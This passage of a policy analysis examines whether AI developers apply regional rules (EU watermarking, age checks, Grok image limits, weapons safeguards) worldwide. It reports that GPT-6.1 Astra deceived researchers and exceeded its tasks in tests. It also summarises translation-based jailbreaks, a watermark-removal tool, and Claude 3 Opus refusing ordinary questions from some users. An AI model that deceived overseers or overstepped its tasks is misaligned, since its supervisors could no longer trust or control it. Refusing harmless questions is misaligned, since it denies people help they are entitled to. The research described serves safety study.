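The duty behind that code is a good test of the Brussels effect because several companies faced it at once and could choose how widely to apply it. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, sound or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to Conventus Law's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for general-purpose models, but small and medium-sized companies face the lower of the two amounts.

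Marking an image is fairly simple, since a developer can attach a signed note to the file. A note attached to a text file is lost when someone copies the text, so developers put a statistical pattern into the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates, such as "grey" and "overcast" for a cold day. Normally the choice between them is random. With a watermark, it depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern more often than they would by chance.

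According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the watermark adds no words and has a negligible effect on speed. Anthropic adapted the method from Google DeepMind, which tested it by watermarking some of the answers its Gemini chatbot gave to real users and found no significant difference in users' ratings. The watermark is weaker where only one word will do, as in a sum or much computer code, so it doesn't affect the user there but is also harder to detect.

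Three leading developers have made different choices:

| Developer | Text from its own apps | Text through its API | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Marked worldwide | Marked worldwide | Signed note in the file, worldwide |
| OpenAI | Marked in the EU only | Marked only if the customer turns it on, in any country | Signed note and watermark, with no regional limit |
| Google | Marked, with no regional limit | Marked | Marked |

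Anthropic's choice is the clearest case of a European AI rule changing a product worldwide. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the choice ten days after the duty began. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the marks also appear when customers use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and by early December Anthropic had extended them to many models it released before August. On six of these older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

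Anthropic says it has no "durable way to scope it by region" yet. It doesn't say that one version is cheaper. This fits Bradford's idea that a technical obstacle to dividing a product can spread a rule to other regions. It also fits her warning that such obstacles may not last, since Anthropic is still evaluating other approaches.

Anthropic can refuse service to users in particular countries, but it can't switch off a watermark for Americans. One likely reason is that mistakes about a user's location matter more for watermarking. If Anthropic wrongly treats someone in Lyon as an American, it sends unmarked text to a European user and may break the law. Such mistakes are more likely on the API, where Anthropic often can't see the end user. The AI Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if people use its system's output inside the EU.

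In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it would watermark text from ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Reece (2026), a software developer, noted on his blog that the watermarks would apply only in the EU. OpenAI said a regional start would give it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". API customers anywhere could turn on the watermark for some models, but it was off by default, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026).

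Leaving the choice to API customers means OpenAI doesn't have to locate end users, because a company that sells an app knows more than OpenAI about where its users are. But customers then take on the work of complying. Conventus Law's title indicates that a company that builds a product on someone else's model can acquire the marking duty itself. A Berlin firm that sells a letter-writing app built on OpenAI's models might therefore need to turn the watermark on. If the firm used a supported Claude model, the text would already be marked, although Anthropic tells customers to assess their own duties.

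By this formula, the two companies may have chosen differently because OpenAI expects to lose more users. In 2024 it dropped a plan to watermark ChatGPT's text, although the technology had been ready for nearly a year. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Scraps ChatGPT Watermarking Plans* reports that almost 30% of surveyed users said they would use ChatGPT less if OpenAI went ahead. If those users cut their use by a tenth, total use would fall by about 3%. In the invented example, that would make a regional version cheaper than a global one.

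Anthropic's early experience suggests a smaller loss. According to RightsTech's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* (2026), the company said it had seen no notable drop in usage, though users' attitudes were reportedly changing. Anthropic said this within weeks of the first watermarks, when only its newest models carried them, and it had reason to reassure investors and customers. People also often predict bigger changes in their own behaviour than they make.

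Some users object to the watermark because they fear it will make text they wrote themselves, and used Claude only to edit, look entirely AI-generated. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that he says removes the watermark from Claude's text.

OpenAI's treatment of images supports this explanation. It puts both a signed note and a watermark on images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API, with no regional limit. The company has the same lawyers and the same European duty for images as for text. But few people mind if others can tell that a picture is computer-made, while many pass off generated text as their own or worry that a reader will suspect it. OpenAI began adding the image watermark in May 2026, before the duty applied, so European law may not have been its main reason.

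Google's case is weak evidence for the Brussels effect for the same reason. Google DeepMind (2024) announced text watermarking in the Gemini app in May 2024, more than two years before the duty began, and presented it as a response to misinformation and phishing. The company may have anticipated the AI Act, which EU lawmakers had largely agreed by then. Google also marks text sent through its API, but people could be confused about this even after asking. On the company's developer forum, the question *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* was first answered no, and a later reply corrected this.

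American law is another possible cause. CREATe notes that a similar Californian law took effect on the same day as the European duty. That law might help explain marks on images, sound and video, but it doesn't cover text. Anthropic attributes its text watermark to the AI Act, and nothing else seems to explain the watermark's timing.

Marking text only in the EU makes the European rule less useful to Europeans. A newspaper editor in Paris who receives an article written with ChatGPT in Boston will find no watermark. The same article written with a current Claude model would have one. Even when text is marked, a detector can miss the watermark. Rijo reports that OpenAI's detector found it in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and in about 95% of those twice as long. After someone changed a quarter of the words, the rate fell to 17%.

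Outsiders can't easily check where the watermarks apply either. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, because it fears that the tool will miss watermarks or report false ones. Anthropic limits its detector to groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own output. The researchers OpenAI approves could test its regional limit by generating text from accounts in several countries and running it through the detector.

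### One safety process for every country

The AI Act also affects what developers do before a release, through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is separate from the one on marking. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a guide for customers, says the company's Frontier Governance Framework explains how its safety practices match this code and other legal requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework builds on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's general policy for evaluating and managing serious risks from its models. OpenAI thus seems to have one process for all countries and a document explaining how that process meets legal requirements.

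The formula predicts a single safety assessment process for all regions. A model's ability to help design a weapon is the same in Paris and Chicago, so testing it twice would add cost and yield little information. A safety assessment also doesn't make the product worse for users elsewhere, so d is close to zero. OpenAI's *Advancing Responsible AI Across Europe* lists system cards, the public reports on a model's safety tests, among the resources for European customers, and people outside Europe can read the same cards. The separate European parts are small, such as a form for requesting documents or complaining about copyright.

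This is weak evidence that the EU changed how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, about nineteen months before the EU's code was finished, so the code may be partly based on what the leading companies were already doing. European rules could still matter if a company wanted to abandon those practices, because it would have to keep them for Europe and would probably find it cheaper to keep them for everyone.

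### Place and nationality

Anthropic could not apply the American export order of June 2026 only to the people it covered. The company could have blocked users abroad almost at once, but it could not identify the foreign nationals in the United States. In the formula, S was too high for any regional version in the short term, so withholding the models also cost Anthropic its profit from Americans.

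Suppose a developer earns $10 million a month from foreigners and $40 million from Americans. An eighteen-day ban on serving foreigners would cost it about $6 million if it can separate the two groups, and about $30 million if it can't and has to cut off everyone.

A nationality check that cost $20 million to build would pay for itself after half a month of serving Americans again. But if it took two months to build, it would be worthwhile only if the order lasted more than two and a half months. Some Americans would also refuse to upload a passport.

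Officials worked around the problem by approving named organisations, whose identity Anthropic already knew from its contracts. This is cheaper than checking individuals, but it can't restore public access. The public got Fable 5 back only when the government withdrew the order.

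## Whether protections against harm differ by country

Developers vary some protections against harm by country. The social network X said it would block certain pictures only where they are illegal, and OpenAI has introduced protections for teenagers in different regions at different times. For severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon, the leading American developers publish policies that base safeguards on what a model can do, regardless of where its users live. Some gaps are accidental. For example, a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in a language its developer barely tested.

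### Pictures that only some countries ban

In early January 2026 people were using Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot, as Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*. On 14 January X announced new limits, which DW and Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) quote:

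- No user in any country could have the Grok account on X edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis.
- X would geoblock the generation of new images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever such images are illegal.
- Only paying subscribers could create or edit images through the Grok account at all.

Some reports treated the bans on editing and generating as one. Kurtenbach's Associated Press article says Grok refuses to edit photos only where that is illegal, while *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* distinguishes the two bans. The editing ban protects a woman in a picture wherever she and the user live, but whether the generation ban applies depends on the user's country.

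X's geoblock applies in the UK (TechSpot, 2026), so a user in Manchester cannot generate a picture of a British actress in underwear. A user in a country without a law against such pictures still can, and may then post one where people in Manchester will see it. X also promised to remove posts that show nudity without the subject's consent, but a picture in underwear may not count as nudity. The geoblock is therefore better at keeping X within each country's law than at protecting the people depicted.

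Differences in protection between X's own products may have mattered as much as differences between countries. According to TechSpot, an earlier restriction had stopped only free users who asked for edits in public replies to Grok, while the same tool still worked on the desktop site and in the app. The day after the new announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures by clicking on them and typing a request. Rachel Morrogh, who runs the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, called the move "not enough", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026).

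Malaysia and Indonesia lifted their blocks within about three weeks. The European Commission, which had at first taken note of X's changes, opened a formal investigation on 26 January. X did not list in its statement the places where it would geoblock images, so an outsider has to test each country separately. Even then, a refusal could come from the geoblock, the worldwide ban or a general filter on sexual images.

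Google's limits on pictures of people are less well known because they are in a setting only programmers use. A request to Veo, Google's video generator, can specify whether the video may show only adults or people of any age. In a post on Google's forum, *Request allowlist access for Veo 3.1 person generation* (2026), a developer in Sweden says the company's documentation allows only the adults-only option in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa.

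This gives children in those regions somewhat more protection from fake videos, but it also hinders, say, a toy company making an advert. No single law covers both Sweden and Saudi Arabia, so the list looks more like Google's own caution than compliance with one statute. The rule may also be stricter in practice than on paper. The Swedish developer reported that since 22 July 2026 Veo had rejected even requests that used the adults-only value, with an error message that the value was "currently not supported". That could be a fault or an unannounced restriction.

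Google's discontinued image generator, Imagen, had a similar regional limit. Google scheduled every Imagen model to shut down on 17 August 2026 and directed developers to its Gemini image models, according to its Hindi migration guide, *Imagen से Gemini Nano Banana मॉडल पर माइग्रेट करना*.

### Election answers

Google first limited its chatbot's election answers in individual countries, then extended the limits more widely. In December 2023 it announced that the chatbot would answer fewer election questions ahead of the American vote. On 12 March 2024 it announced similar limits for India, weeks before the general election there. An Indian minister had recently accused Gemini of breaking the law with an answer about the prime minister, Narendra Modi, and the government had briefly told companies to seek permission before releasing unreliable AI models.

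Google then extended the limits to other countries that were voting in 2024. Gemini directed users who asked about a candidate to Google Search. In March 2025, after most of those elections, TechCrunch reported that Gemini was still declining many questions about politicians.

By then the regional difference had largely disappeared, and users everywhere had the cautious version. Dozens of countries vote each year, so a company that switched the election limits on and off would have to follow every electoral calendar and decide what to tell voters living abroad. The limits protect voters from invented polling dates and false claims about candidates, but they also withhold correct answers.

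### Teenagers

OpenAI's protections for minors and its health feature both reached regions at different times in 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Protections for minors in ChatGPT | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| 7 January | | Waiting list opens, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK |
| 20 January | Age prediction starts; the EU is to follow "in the coming weeks" | |
| 23 July | | General launch, in the United States only |
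| 18 August | ChatGPT for Teens launches; the EU is still to follow on age prediction | |
| November | OpenAI's help page no longer mentions a delay in the EU | Still only in the United States |

ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the subjects they discuss, the times of day they use it and the age of the account. If it concludes that the user may be a minor, it switches the account to a version for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, that version reduces graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. Adults switched by mistake can prove their age through an outside company, Persona.

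In January, OpenAI attributed the EU's wait to "regional requirements" in *Our approach to age prediction*. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live* found the same sentence on the company's help page on 18 August, but it was gone by late November. OpenAI has not announced there that the EU rollout is complete, and its help page *ChatGPT for Teens* offers the teenage version to "eligible" accounts without listing countries.

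The delay affected European teenagers who had lied about their age. The main purpose of age prediction is to find them. A 15-year-old in Lyon who gave a true age when signing up would get the protections anyway, but one who claimed to be 25 would be treated as an adult while age prediction was unavailable.

OpenAI did not name the regional requirements, but data protection law is the most likely explanation. To identify children, the company has to analyse how everyone uses the service, and the GDPR restricts such profiling. European adults avoided that analysis, and the risk of being mistaken for minors, for at least seven months. The law therefore seems to have delayed a protection for minors in order to protect privacy. Meta similarly complained that privacy law delayed its facial recognition tool against scam adverts.

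How users prove their age also differs by country. Persona may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, and OpenAI says Persona may ask for both in Italy. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for four weeks in spring 2023, partly because OpenAI did not check users' ages. Requiring both makes it harder for an Italian child to use an older sibling's ID, but it also means that Italian adults hand over more personal data.

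Mitchell (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Teens with safety in Australia* that ChatGPT's teenage version became the default for Australians identified as under 18.

OpenAI's system cards now include tests of how its models treat under-18s on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and violence, according to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). These tests cover only users the model already knows to be teenagers. Countries are most likely to differ in how often the age prediction fails to recognise a teenager, which the tests do not measure. A system trained on American habits might mistake a Spanish teenager who is usually online late in the evening for an adult. An outsider with a few test accounts could not estimate that error rate for one country, let alone compare several.

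### Health advice

ChatGPT Health is a separate space in ChatGPT where users can connect medical records and fitness data. When OpenAI introduced it in January 2026, people with personal accounts could join the waiting list in most countries, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Pye (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Health* that OpenAI confirmed the UK and the EU would have to wait until it had worked through additional compliance measures.

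In July, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to the general public only in the United States, as it announced in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). In mid-November it had still not given a date for other countries, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms* (2026). European law cannot explain the whole delay, because Canadians and Australians are waiting too. One practical obstacle is that ChatGPT Health gets medical records through an American partner that connects American healthcare providers, so every other country would need its own partner.

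It is unclear whether people outside the United States are safer without the feature, because they can still ask ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms. OpenAI says more than 230 million people a week ask it about health or wellness. In the health space, OpenAI adds encryption beyond that of ordinary chats, keeps conversations separate from other chats and does not use them to train its models. A woman in Madrid who pastes her blood test into an ordinary chat gets none of these protections by default, though she can opt out of having her chats used for training.

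Users covered by the GDPR are not invited to connect their whole medical history to ChatGPT Health, and they also have stronger legal protection. The GDPR treats health data as especially sensitive whoever holds it. HIPAA, the main American law on medical privacy, covers hospitals and insurers but not consumer products like ChatGPT Health, as OpenAI acknowledges in its help page *What is ChatGPT Health?*. Americans therefore have the feature but depend largely on OpenAI's own promises about their data.

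### Therapy in Illinois

Protections can also vary within a country. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. AEI's *Illinois bans AI therapy* reports that Ash, an app marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, responded by blocking users in the state. The Washington Examiner's *Illinois becomes first state to ban AI therapy* reports that people who tried to set up a profile there got a message instead.

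The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, according to Baker Donelson's *Illinois passes extensive law regulating AI in behavioral health*. If the state counted each user as a violation, the developer of an app with 1,000 users could owe $10 million. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, so withholding the app there is probably cheaper for a small company than risking the penalty. Ash could not have complied by changing a few answers, because the law prohibits this kind of product.

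Bob Morgan, the Democratic legislator who sponsored the Illinois law, argued that unqualified chatbots with no malpractice liability should not replace mental healthcare. *Illinois follows Nevada, prohibiting certain uses of chatbots* objects that the laws in both states also remove helpful tools, including specialised systems that licensed professionals might use to choose treatments.

Which side is right depends on what people in Illinois do instead. Some may see a therapist, while others may take the same problems to a general chatbot, which is not sold as therapy and may have been tested less for that purpose than a specialised app. There is no public record of where people turned away by Ash go next, so the law's effect on safety is hard to measure from outside.

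### Weapons and cyberattacks

Developers' published policies on the most severe harms do not vary by region. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, classes a model as "High" risk in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI releases such a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar policies, with thresholds that are also based on a model's abilities, not the user's country. OpenAI's rules on localization forbid local versions from helping with such harms.

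Varying safeguards against chemical and biological weapons by country would make little sense. An attacker could use a virtual private network to appear to be in the country with the weakest safeguards, and a pathogen released in one country can infect people in another. Local law also gives developers little reason to vary these safeguards, since hardly any government wants its residents to get help with nerve agents.

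The public in every country gets the same restricted model. The exceptions are vetted organisations, which can get versions with fewer safeguards, as with Mythos 5. In practice most of these organisations have been American, so defenders in some countries have better tools than those in others.

Published policies are weaker evidence than tests, because a developer could make a classifier stricter in one country without mentioning it. A user there would only notice a few more refusals.

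When a developer finds that a model itself is unsafe, it tends to stop the release everywhere. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI cancelled the model because, in internal tests, it did not follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, which would have made these faults more dangerous.

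A regional version would not have solved that problem, because a model that deceives the people supervising it would do so in any country. OpenAI would have had to change the model itself. Country lists and feature switches are useful when the same behaviour is acceptable in one place and illegal in another. The shutdown of Fable 5 was also worldwide, but only because Anthropic could not check users' nationality.

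People in different countries may still get different protection because they use different developers' models. In CAISI's September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

CAISI tested downloaded copies, so its results do not reflect any filters in DeepSeek's own app. People in mainland China mostly use Chinese models. If the gap persists in newer models and the filters do not close it, misuse is easier there, even though no company has chosen to protect Chinese users less. Because the weights are public, criminals in other countries can download the same model.

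### Protection that weakens in other languages

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of such requests and good refusals, and most of these examples have been in English. A model learns much of its general ability from text in many languages, so it may understand a harmful request in Zulu without having learned to refuse it.

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach showed that GPT-4's protections were weaker in some languages than in English. They machine-translated 520 harmful English requests into other languages, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back. GPT-4 gave harmful help with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, about 53% in Zulu and about 43% in Scots Gaelic. An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79% of the requests.

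The problem still appeared in later tests, although OpenAI has long since replaced that model and developers have had time to add training in more languages. In 2025 the international network of government AI safety institutes published the results of a joint exercise led by Singapore, with testers from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The exercise covered two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

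The testers translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Both people and an AI model graded the answers. The safeguards varied in strength by language and kind of harm.

The automated grader's reliability also varied from case to case, which makes the exercise harder to interpret but also more useful. If an AI grader reads Telugu badly, a developer relying on it may wrongly believe that its model's safeguards work in Telugu. The testers also concluded that prompts need adapting to the local culture, because a literal translation of an American scam may not resemble any scam in Kenya.

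The two models are much less capable than the leading hosted models of late 2026, and hosted services add their own classifiers, so the exercise provides little evidence of how large the gap is in ChatGPT or Claude today. But a classifier can have the same weakness if its developer trained it mainly on English examples. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), by Yong and colleagues, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that safety research still centred heavily on English and that even other widely spoken languages received little attention.

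Weaker protections in one language can harm people everywhere or mainly that language's speakers, depending on the type of harm. If a model will explain how to write malicious software when asked in Zulu, an attacker in Ohio can translate the request, so people in every country are less safe. If it misses signs of suicidal thoughts in Kiswahili, the people harmed are Kiswahili speakers, most of whom live in East Africa. The second case is close to a regional difference in protection, although the developer's software never checks users' locations.

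A model can also be too cautious in some languages, refusing harmless questions because it cannot judge them well. People who use those languages then get less help without being any safer.

### Changing only the country

None of these language tests compares how a service treats people in different countries who ask the same question in the same language. The closest experiment, in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 factual and scientific questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin.

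Claude 3 Opus refused about 11% of questions from users described as less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% of questions that came with no user biography. It also answered less accurately for users described as Iranian than for equally educated Americans. The refusals protected nobody, because the questions were ordinary. Some were about topics such as nuclear power and anatomy, and the model answered them correctly for other users.

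Claude 3 Opus is an old model, and few users give a chatbot their biography. But chatbots now remember earlier conversations, and many services give the model a user's approximate location. A model could therefore treat people differently by country without being instructed to by its developer. This would be harder to detect than a geoblock, because it would appear as a slightly higher rate of refusals and not in the company's settings.

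Ablove and colleagues varied the user's real location when they tested Chinese chatbots, but they measured political filters rather than protections against harm. A similar test of those protections would send the same requests from several countries, keeping the language and type of account the same.

Testing whether protections differ by country would take many requests, because leading models already refuse most dangerous ones. If a service gave harmful help with 2% of such requests in one country and 4% in another, a tester would need about 1,140 requests per country to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a gap between 10% and 30% would take only about 60 per country.

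Outsiders who test whether protections differ by country risk losing their accounts if they send thousands of requests about weapons or malicious software. Using a virtual private network may not make them appear to be in another country, since the service might locate users by other clues. Developers could make the comparison far more easily because they already hold the logs. They could publish refusal rates by country and language for requests that their classifiers flag, though these rates would need careful interpretation because people in different countries ask different things.
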